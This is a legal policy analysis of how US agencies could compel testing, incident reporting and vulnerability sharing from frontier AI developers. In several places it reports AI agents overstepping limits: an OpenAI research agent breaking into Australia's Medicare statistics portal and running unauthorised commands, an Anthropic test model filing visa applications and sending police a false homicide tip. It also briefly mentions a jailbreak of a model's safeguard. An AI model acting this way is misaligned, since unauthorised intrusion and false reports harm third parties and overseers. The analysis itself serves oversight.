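In a settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could go further and ask a developer to accept regular independent tests of its models' cyber capabilities and safeguards, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Its data-security settlements often require companies to get an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. The tests would have to relate to the conduct in the case, and the order would have to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable security without defining it. A settlement is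 still one of the more plausible ways to make testing compulsory under existing law, but it could take years and would bind only the companies that signed it.

### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

Until June 2026, a statute let the president remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the Court concluded that the president must be able to fire the officials who exercise it.

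The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case that had upheld the same protection. According to the National Law Review, the new ruling left the agency with two commissioners, both from the president's party, although it was designed to have five from both parties.

A president who wants to know what frontier models can do could now tell the Commission to send section 6(b) orders to eight developers, and could replace any commissioner who refused. President Trump had already claimed some control over independent agencies in a February 2025 order that required them to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. After *Slaughter*, he can enforce that requirement by firing agency leaders who don't comply.

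The ruling doesn't give the Commission any new powers. Neither the president nor the Commission can use section 5 against a dangerous model without showing deception or an unfair injury to consumers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural laws that agencies must follow, including the Paperwork Reduction Act. A court would still decide whether to enforce a demand for information.

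The ruling lets the White House use the FTC more quickly and easily, but it also gives developers more reason to worry about how officials will use their answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might not have given such agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them. If they are right, Congress has a good reason to reconsider section 6(b), but their argument gives a developer no obvious defense against an order today.

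### The White House's demand for incident reports

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. On October 9, the task force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

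The announcement followed a report from Anthropic to the State Department. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model hadn't hacked its systems. Philadelphia police separately said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

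The task force's statement didn't cite a statute or specify a penalty. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. Like an executive order, the statement doesn't bind private companies by itself.

The FTC might be able to enforce part of the demand indirectly. If a developer tells the public that it promptly discloses incidents and then hides one, the Commission could treat the promise as deceptive. This would work only against developers that had made such a promise, and the Commission would have to learn of the incident some other way.

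### The 72-hour law for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires a covered organization to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law also gives companies some protection from lawsuits over what they report.

The duty begins only when a final CISA rule takes effect, which does not appear to have happened yet. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026.

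The proposal would probably cover most leading AI developers. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though AI itself is not. CISA proposed to include any organization in these sectors that is too large to count as a small business, as well as information technology companies of any size that knowingly supply the federal government. It estimated that the rule would cover more than 316,000 organizations. Many companies complained that this was too broad, so the final version may be narrower.

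Even a covered developer would have to report only incidents it experiences itself. If hackers stole the weights of Anthropic's Mythos 5, Anthropic would have 72 hours to tell CISA. If Mythos 5 broke into a power company, the power company would have to report the break-in, but it might not know that an AI model was responsible. A developer would also not have to report a test showing that its new model could break into power companies.

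### CISA's subpoenas

CISA has two narrow subpoena powers. Congress granted the first in the annual defense law for 2021. If CISA finds an internet-connected system with a specific security flaw and can't identify the system's owner, it can subpoena an internet provider for the customer's name and contact details. CISA must warn the owner within seven days of receiving those details. The power covers critical infrastructure but not personal devices.

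This power could become more useful as models find more flaws. Suppose a developer told CISA that its model could take over a certain type of water-pump controller, and CISA found 400 of them online. CISA could identify the utilities that owned the controllers and tell them to make repairs. But it couldn't use the subpoena to ask the developer what else the model could do.

The second power comes from the 2022 law and depends on the same unfinished rule. If CISA believes a covered organization has failed to report an incident, it can ask for information and, after 72 hours without an adequate response, issue a subpoena. The Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. CISA can use it to help establish what happened in an incident, but not to survey what models can do.

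### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which brought it under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyber incidents. Alphabet and Microsoft were already subject to it. A listed company must publicly describe an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision. The attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

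The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly be material. But the rule defines an incident as something that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them, so an agent breaking into someone else's website would not normally count, even if the attack began on the developer's servers.

Other securities laws partly fill this gap. A listed developer would have to tell investors about an attack by its agent if the resulting lawsuits or lost customers seriously threatened its business. Describing such attacks as a hypothetical risk after one had occurred could also mislead investors. Investors want to know how an attack affects the company, and that effect may be small even if the model's abilities are alarming.

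### Bank examiners

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank did the work itself, even when they don't suspect a violation. The law lists tasks such as bookkeeping and statistical work, along with "similar functions", so it probably covers an AI model that screens payments for fraud. It is less clear whether it covers one that drafts advertisements.

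An examiner could ask the developer how it tested the model and might ask to see it tested again. The examination would focus on the service the bank uses, so it normally wouldn't include an unreleased model. But if a developer gives a bank early access to a model so the bank can look for weaknesses in its own software, and that work counts as a covered service, examiners might be able to see the model before the public does.

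Banks must also notify their regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. A company that provides covered services must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. Neither duty applies to a developer whose agent attacks an unrelated organization.

The president has less control over the Federal Reserve than over the other regulators. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the job protections of the Fed's governors, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

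### The Medicare breach under American rules

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get nonpublic data from another government body. It then found a way to make the portal's server run commands without a password.

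The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company didn't email Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's national cyber officials didn't hear about it for nine days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response.

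If the portal had belonged to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs U.S. federal health insurance for older people, CISA would probably have heard soon after someone read OpenAI's email, or within an hour of CMS confirming the flaw at the latest. Under a 2014 law and CISA's guidelines, federal agencies must report security incidents to CISA within one hour of their security team identifying a possible compromise. CMS would also have had to tell Congress within seven days if it judged the incident "major", which is doubtful for a breach that exposed no personal information.

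The one-hour rule would have prevented much of the delay inside the government, but not the 83 days before the agency learned of the breach. None of the federal rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the agency. OpenAI was not the victim, so the 2022 law would not have applied to it even if a final rule had been in force. The securities rule would not have applied to a publicly traded developer in the same position, because the breach didn't endanger the developer's own systems.

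The answer would be similar if the agent had attacked a private hospital. Once the rule under the 2022 law was in force, a covered hospital would have 72 hours to report the attack. Federal health-privacy law would require the hospital to notify patients within 60 days, but only if the agent had accessed their information.

The closest reporting duty for developers is in a state law, California's 2025 frontier AI law, which requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably doesn't cover a breach that exposed some program files and hurt nobody.

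Australia plans to close this gap with legislation requiring AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

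If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it, Services Australia would have learned of it by August 15, almost four weeks sooner than it did. The agency would still have gone eight weeks without knowing, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. A reporting law would work much better if it also required developers to monitor their agents as they run.

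American agencies could try to create a similar duty without Congress. The FTC can require annual and special reports under section 6(b), so it might order each developer to file a report whenever an AI agent gets into an outside system without permission. BIS could try the same under the DPA. Neither agency appears to have used its power to require immediate incident reports, and a developer could argue that Congress meant to authorize only studies and surveys. A contract clause requiring these reports would be legally safer but would cover only developers that sell to the government.

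Incident reports would also be a poor way to learn what a new model can do, because a model that could break into a hospital's network on request, but never did so on its own, would generate none. The FTC could have used a section 6(b) order in the spring to ask OpenAI how often its internal agents broke into simulated servers. Officials might have learned from the answer that an agent could get into a government portal, but probably not that one would do so while researching medical spending.

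## How can AI security information be shared lawfully?

A developer can lawfully tell the government, a software company or even a competitor about vulnerabilities its model has found. A 2015 law protects the developer from most lawsuits for doing so, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. No general federal law requires a developer to report such a finding, the government to pass it on, or private companies to repair their systems.

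Suppose a developer's unreleased model finds 600 previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that hospitals and water utilities use. The software's maker has to write the repairs, called patches, and thousands of operators have to install them. Several laws apply to this process.

### From the developer to the software's maker

The quickest lawful way to share information about a security flaw is to tell the product's maker privately and agree on a date for publishing the details. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and it needs no government involvement.

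The first legal question is how the model found the flaws. A developer can generally study open-source code on its own computers, but letting the model probe a hospital's live network without permission could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The 2015 information-sharing law (6 U.S.C. 1501 and following) protects sharing a finding, but it doesn't excuse breaking into a network to get it.

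The law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. A patch is a defensive measure. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of several things, including:

- a security vulnerability
- a method of exploiting a vulnerability or defeating a security control
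- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law bars its disclosure

The 600 findings plainly qualify. Before sharing them, the developer must remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The law also doesn't override contracts, so a developer that found the flaws while working for a customer must check what it promised that customer about secrecy.

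### Does a test score count?

A test score probably doesn't count as an indicator. If a developer reports that its model completed a simulated attack in eight runs out of ten, it has described a tool, not a weakness in anyone's system. The score probably isn't an "attribute of a cybersecurity threat" either, because the law defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm one, and an unreleased model on its developer's servers hasn't taken any such action.

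Parts of the logs behind the score may qualify. If the logs show how the model got past a commercial firewall, that part describes a method of defeating a security control. A jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 is harder to classify. The safeguard it defeats protects other people's computers from the model, while the law's definition of a security control seems to refer to a system's own defenses.

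The law is therefore much better suited to sharing what a model finds than how capable it is. To protect its test scores, a developer would have to rely on an agreement with CAISI or on ordinary confidentiality law.

### Sharing among competitors

Two developers might want to compare findings so that they don't both report the same 600 flaws. Antitrust law restricts some cooperation between competitors, but the 2015 law exempts exchanges of indicators and defensive measures, as well as help with preventing or investigating a threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing or dividing up a market.

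It also probably wouldn't cover an agreement to delay a product. Suppose three developers agreed not to release models above a certain level of cyber capability until hospitals had installed the patches. The delay might improve security, but competitors who jointly hold back products risk an antitrust suit.

Section 708 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4558) gives companies a defense against federal and state antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Ball and Frazier mention this power only in passing, but it could support cooperation that the 2015 law doesn't cover, such as a common release schedule or shared methods for blocking misuse.

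The approvals take time:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC's chair, and gets the attorney general's approval before consulting the companies.
3. The official announces and chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement. The government keeps a full transcript, and the meetings are open unless officials have grounds to close them.
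4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.

The agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it. In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA held a public meeting on a draft agreement among medical suppliers, which took effect that August. A three-month process is too slow for a single batch of vulnerabilities, so developers would need an agreement in place before the next dangerous model arrived. They would also have to prove in court that they had followed it. The agreement could not force anyone to join.

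### Sending the findings to the government

Before 2015, companies had good reasons to hesitate before sharing security information. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, written while Congress was debating the legislation, listed companies' fears that the government might release their information in response to a public records request or use it against them in a regulatory action. Companies also worried about losing intellectual property rights.

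The 2015 law exempts shared indicators from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, and from similar state laws. Sharing an indicator doesn't waive its trade-secret protection. Regulators may not use an indicator to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. The FTC could still ask for the same facts in its own investigation.

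The protection from lawsuits is narrower. To qualify, a company sharing information electronically with the government generally has to use the channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs through CISA. A developer that emailed its 600 findings to the NSA would keep the FOIA exemption but might lose the protection from lawsuits. Developers could easily make this mistake because the NSA has an early role in assessing models under Executive Order 14409.

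Other laws give some protection to information that doesn't count as an indicator. FOIA itself exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information a company customarily keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer's unpublished test scores would probably meet that standard. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their jobs.

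These laws need not prevent CISA from warning a software maker about flaws that an AI model found. CISA could pass on the flaws and keep confidential how the model found them, which is the AI developer's main secret. The software maker can usually repair the flaws without knowing the method.

### The December 11 expiry

Congress has already let the 2015 law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The first lapse lasted about six weeks in the fall of 2025. The stopgap spending law that moved the DPA's expiry date also gave the 2015 law its latest extension (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of November 23, the 2015 law was still due to expire on December 11, and Congress does not appear to have renewed it since.

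Banks, utilities and other industries want the annual defense bill to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House has included an extension in its version of the bill, according to Global Finance. The obstacle is in the Senate, where Homeland Security Committee chair Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

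A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but it would remove the shield against lawsuits and the antitrust exemption for new exchanges. Lawyers would then have to consider each exchange under ordinary law. Information that a company shared before the lapse keeps its protection.

Companies can still share threat information under contracts and coordinated disclosure without the legal shield, so AEI, a conservative think tank, seems to overstate the effect of losing it when it says that threat sharing came to a halt. The shield also hasn't been enough to keep companies in the government's program. Global Finance quotes a finding that CISA's automated sharing service had 87 non-federal participants, down from 252 in 2020. Participation was already low in 2023 and 2024, before the shield first lapsed. Renewing it would remove a legal risk but wouldn't by itself persuade companies that the service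 is worth using.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, would give a developer a partial substitute. If the developer voluntarily gives CISA nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure and asks for protection, the information is exempt from FOIA. CISA can still issue warnings that conceal the source. But the law has no antitrust exemption, and it does little for a company that shares information directly with another company.

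### Whether the government discloses or keeps a flaw

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose an unpatched flaw or keep it secret for uses such as spying. The most recent public version dates from November 2017 and covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known.

An agency that finds a software flaw submits it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the NSA, which acts as secretariat, notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If they disagree, a board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Its members come from the military and intelligence agencies as well as departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against how widely the product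 is used and how much harm an attacker could do. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the product's maker, within seven business days if possible. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

The process is a policy, not a statute, so a hospital can't sue over officials' failure to disclose a flaw in its software. The policy also lets confidentiality agreements limit disclosure, so a developer that gives officials findings under a strict agreement could make it harder for them to warn anyone.

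The volume of vulnerabilities is another problem. The intelligence community reported that the government disclosed 39 through the process in fiscal year 2023. A board that debates vulnerabilities one at a time would struggle with 600 found by a single model. It would do better to disclose them by default and debate only the few that an agency asked to keep secret.

The 2015 law may give a developer more protection here than the policy does. It lets the government use shared indicators only for listed purposes, such as protecting information systems, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes, and foreign espionage isn't one of them. On a plain reading, the NSA could not take a flaw that a developer had shared under the law and use it to break into a Chinese network. But if the NSA found the same flaw by running the model itself, the law would not restrict how it used the flaw.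 Outsiders also could not easily learn if officials had broken the rule.

The developer already knows about the flaws, which is its best protection against official delay. Unless it has agreed to stay silent, it can tell the software's maker the same day it tells the government.

### Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check what companies find, and help distribute patches. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. CISA, the Pentagon, open-source software groups, and infrastructure companies support it.

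Gold Eagle receives vulnerability reports through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates for the government. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can submit a vulnerability, anonymously if they wish, and Gold Eagle then sorts it and works on a response. VINCE later publishes vulnerabilities and suggested repairs.

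At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities from across industries and coordinating scans to verify them. It gave no figures for reports received or patches installed, so outsiders can't tell whether the program has made repairs faster. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

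That help would matter in the example of the 600 flaws. If the software's maker could repair ten a week, it would need more than a year to repair them all. The Carnegie Mellon team has traditionally published a flaw 45 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not a patch exists. On that schedule, the maker would have fixed about 64 flaws when all 600 became public, so the order of repair and any exception to the schedule would matter a great deal. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the launch announcement didn't specify how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software company could warn customers outside the program.

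Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate companies, not to order them to fix flaws. The June order couldn't give participants new protection from lawsuits, so they depend on the 2015 law. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that an official acknowledged this dependence at the launch. If Congress lets the law lapse on December 11, Gold Eagle can continue, but companies' lawyers will have more reason to advise against participating.

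### Who has to install the patches?

Under a 2014 law (44 U.S.C. 3553), the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, can issue binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies. The June order told CISA to issue more of them within 30 days to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, as Alston & Bird explains. These directives don't cover the Pentagon, intelligence agencies or national security systems, which have their own rules.

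In a 2021 directive, CISA told agencies to fix flaws on a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, usually within two weeks for new ones. A flaw that only an AI model had found would not belong on that list. But CISA can issue an emergency directive without waiting for an attack. In July 2020, it gave agencies about a day to protect Windows servers from a serious flaw, although it knew of no attackers exploiting the flaw.

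In the example, CISA could order a federal health agency to install the patches that week, but it could only advise a private hospital or a city water utility to do so. A directive can still help hospitals and utilities indirectly, because a software company that has to supply a patch to federal agencies will usually offer it to all its customers.

Many smaller operators would need money and staff more than advice. Ball and Frazier want to use the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, created in 2021. It becomes available only after the secretary of homeland security declares that a specific significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and that other resources are likely to fall short. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or similar interests. Ball and Frazier assign this declaration to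 CISA's director, but the statute gives it to the secretary, who must consult the National Cyber Director and can't delegate it.

They think the mass release of a model with strong cyber capabilities would probably qualify. That is doubtful, because the statute requires a specific incident, and a product launch is not itself an incident. A high score on a test range would not be enough. The secretary would have a better case after learning that a model could exploit a particular flaw in hospital software, that most hospitals hadn't patched it, and that criminals would have access to the model within days.

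The government does not appear to have made a declaration yet. Even if it does, the fund can provide only limited help. Congress gave it $100 million over five years, enough to give 2,000 hospitals and utilities $50,000 each.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently took findings to the government first, apparently without being legally required to. While testing unreleased models, each separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on December 5, the companies say they promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026).

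The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the first announcement, on December 2. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that the government saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

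The weaknesses would probably count as vulnerabilities under the 2015 law, whose definition includes flaws in a process or procedure as well as in software. If the companies reported them under that law, they will keep its protections even if the law expires on December 11.

The companies could warn the public without naming the weak algorithms because operators already have a replacement. A bank can start moving to the post-quantum standards without knowing what the models found. Ordinary software flaws are harder to handle this way because a hospital, for example, needs a patch for the particular flaw, and attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs.

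The episode is good evidence that leading developers will sometimes report a serious finding voluntarily. The developers involved had a strong interest in reporting it, since their own systems use the same cryptography and an attack exploiting their discovery would have been disastrous for them. A smaller developer with less to lose might not report such a finding.

It is harder to judge how well the government handled the information. The companies are sensibly withholding their methods, but they are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials warned the public after two weeks or four months, or whether the NSA considered using the weaknesses for espionage in the meantime. The companies could publish the dates without helping attackers once operators have replaced the weak cryptography.

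## Which constitutional and procedural limits apply to every option?

Whichever statute officials cite, a developer can argue that the demand exceeds the power Congress granted, that the agency skipped a required step, or that the demand violates the Constitution. Courts would probably uphold an order to hand over existing cyber test results, but probably not an order to hand over a model 30 days before release, mainly because no current statute clearly authorizes it.

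### How far can officials stretch a statute?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must have clear authorization from Congress. A plausible reading of vague words isn't enough. The Supreme Court's leading case is *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The agency had long used a section of the Clean Air Act to make individual power plants run more cleanly. In 2015, it read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" as letting it shift electricity production across the country from coal to gas, wind and solar.

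The Court rejected that reading. The agency had claimed a sweeping new power under a rarely used provision, and its plan would have cost billions of dollars. Running the power grid was outside its usual expertise. Congress had also considered and rejected similar programs several times.

Compulsory pre-release testing would have some of the same weaknesses. No agency appears to have used section 705 of the DPA to run experiments on a company's product, and BIS has little experience measuring cyber capability. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favor restricting dangerous models but have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system for approving them, and they conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. A demand for test results is much safer, because BIS has surveyed industries under section 705 for decades and a few companies can answer questions at modest cost.

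*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the doctrine might defeat even the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order. It cites compliance costs, possible launch delays, and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024, though the state bills are weak evidence of what Congress meant in a 1950 statute. Its stronger objection is that the order pursued broad goals, such as reducing bias and protecting workers, with no clear connection to national defense. The brief also helps the government, because Mehra would accept a demand aimed at a specific threat and even suggests requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure.

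The government's best argument against applying the major questions doctrine is that Congress often gives presidents wide discretion in defense and foreign affairs, where they already have constitutional powers. Mehra cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the United States without applying the doctrine. The 2026 tariff ruling weakened this argument. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as Reason (2026) reported, and that a connection to foreign affairs didn't prevent the doctrine from applying. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, has argued that the doctrine doesn't belong in national security cases. The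 government would therefore have a better chance of defending questions about foreign spies stealing a model than a compulsory test of a product for Americans.

Even if a demand isn't a major question, judges now interpret the statute for themselves. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, they generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. BIS's view on remote access would get little weight, because its June letter to Anthropic contradicted its earlier opinions. ECRA exempts BIS from most APA review, but a court deciding whether BIS had exceeded the statute would probably still interpret the statute for itself.

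The government can also cite *Loper Bright* in its favor. If a statute gives an official discretion, the court must respect that grant and check only that the official stays within the law's limits and reasons sensibly. Section 705 covers information that the president considers "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering the DPA. That wording gives officials room to decide which test results they need. It gives less support for treating a working model as "information", because that question concerns the limits of the power.

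### Notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't treat the president as an agency, so executive orders don't require public comment, but binding agency rules normally do. Mark and Scher estimate 30 to 60 days for comments, with White House reviews of up to 90 days each before and after. The total could reach 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. A developer that released a model every two months could release four in that time.

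Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the White House reviews, but a president could do this alone because the reviews come from an executive order. Rulemaking under the DPA is also faster than they suggest. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking section and requires a comment period of at least 30 days. In urgent circumstances, officials can issue a temporary rule first and take comments later.

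The APA itself exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". Courts read this exception narrowly, because almost any rule can affect another country. The Ninth Circuit, for example, has asked whether public comment would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". BIS might meet that standard for a rule, negotiated with allies, on sending model weights abroad. It would have trouble meeting it for a rule on testing models in California, even if the rule was meant to protect Americans from Russian hackers.

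An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", which is probably the government's better argument in an emergency. In 2004, the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule on revoking pilots' licenses for security reasons, even though officials had issued it without prior comment more than a year after the September 11 attacks. An agency could similarly argue that a new AI model put hospitals in immediate danger. But the argument weakens the longer officials wait, and they have known about AI cyber risks since at least 2023.

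An order to a single company does not require notice and comment, and courts generally let agencies choose between orders and rules. The agency still needs a good explanation for singling out that company.

### Arbitrary decisions

Under the APA, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had dropped a requirement for cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. They thought drivers would detach the belts but never considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency can't ignore an important part of the problem or give an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

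A reporting rule based only on computing power could fail this test if BIS ignored the capable models the rule would miss. A compulsory 30-day testing period would also need an explanation, since a developer could point out that a leading model can finish even a hard cyber range within hours. Officials could reasonably reply that they need the time to repeat the test, try to get around the safeguards, and warn operators of vulnerable systems. They would have to put those reasons in the record when they set the period, not after the developer sued.

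The government's best answer is that judges are supposed to ask whether the agency considered the relevant facts and made a reasonable choice, not whether they would have preferred another policy. Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess predictions about national security. Officials can show a judge classified evidence privately, but if they said only that a model had crossed a secret threshold, the judge would have little to review.

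Courts can normally review an agency's decision under the APA only if it is final and has legal consequences. A phone call asking a developer to delay a launch usually doesn't meet that test, so informal pressure can escape APA review.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act and the number ten

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get OMB approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency usually takes comments for 60 days and then submits the questions to OMB, which has up to another 60 days to decide. The Act covers voluntary questionnaires as well as compulsory ones. If an agency skips the process, it can't penalize anyone for refusing to answer.

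An official could write to every leading American frontier AI developer without reaching the ten-company threshold, which is unusual because most industries have many more companies than that.

OMB's regulations, however, presume that questions to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involve at least ten companies. An agency can rebut the presumption by showing that the industry has fewer than ten, but a developer might answer that dozens of companies train AI models. Officials would do better to list the recipients and explain why they chose each one. They also couldn't send the questions to six companies in January and five more in June without approval, because the limit covers any 12-month period.

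OMB counts a reporting duty in any "rule of general applicability" as involving ten or more companies, even if only four meet the threshold on the day the rule takes effect. This makes sense because a rule, unlike a letter that binds only its recipients, also binds companies that cross the threshold later. The 2024 BIS proposal therefore would have needed approval even if BIS had expected four companies to report instead of up to 15.

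Officials have several ways to move faster. The Act exempts investigations of specific companies, which helps the FTC with its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also exempts intelligence activities, which might cover some questions from the NSA. OMB can approve urgent questions quickly, and BIS has long had standing approval for industrial surveys. Since OMB answers to the president, the Act is more likely to delay a request the White House wants than to stop it.

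OMB's regulations also exclude facts that government employees learn by direct observation. If CAISI's staff ran a model themselves, the results probably wouldn't count as a collection of information. This is one of the few limits that are easier to satisfy with testing than with a questionnaire.

### Compelled disclosure

A demand for written answers makes a company speak, so the First Amendment may apply. The most favorable precedent for the government is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to disclose in his advertisement that clients might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

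*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains why officials can no longer count on this lenient test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is controversial. Companies have since used that decision to challenge required disclosures on many other subjects. For example, courts have blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk.

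In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. The court suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but it objected to making them take positions on politically charged subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same year, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content.

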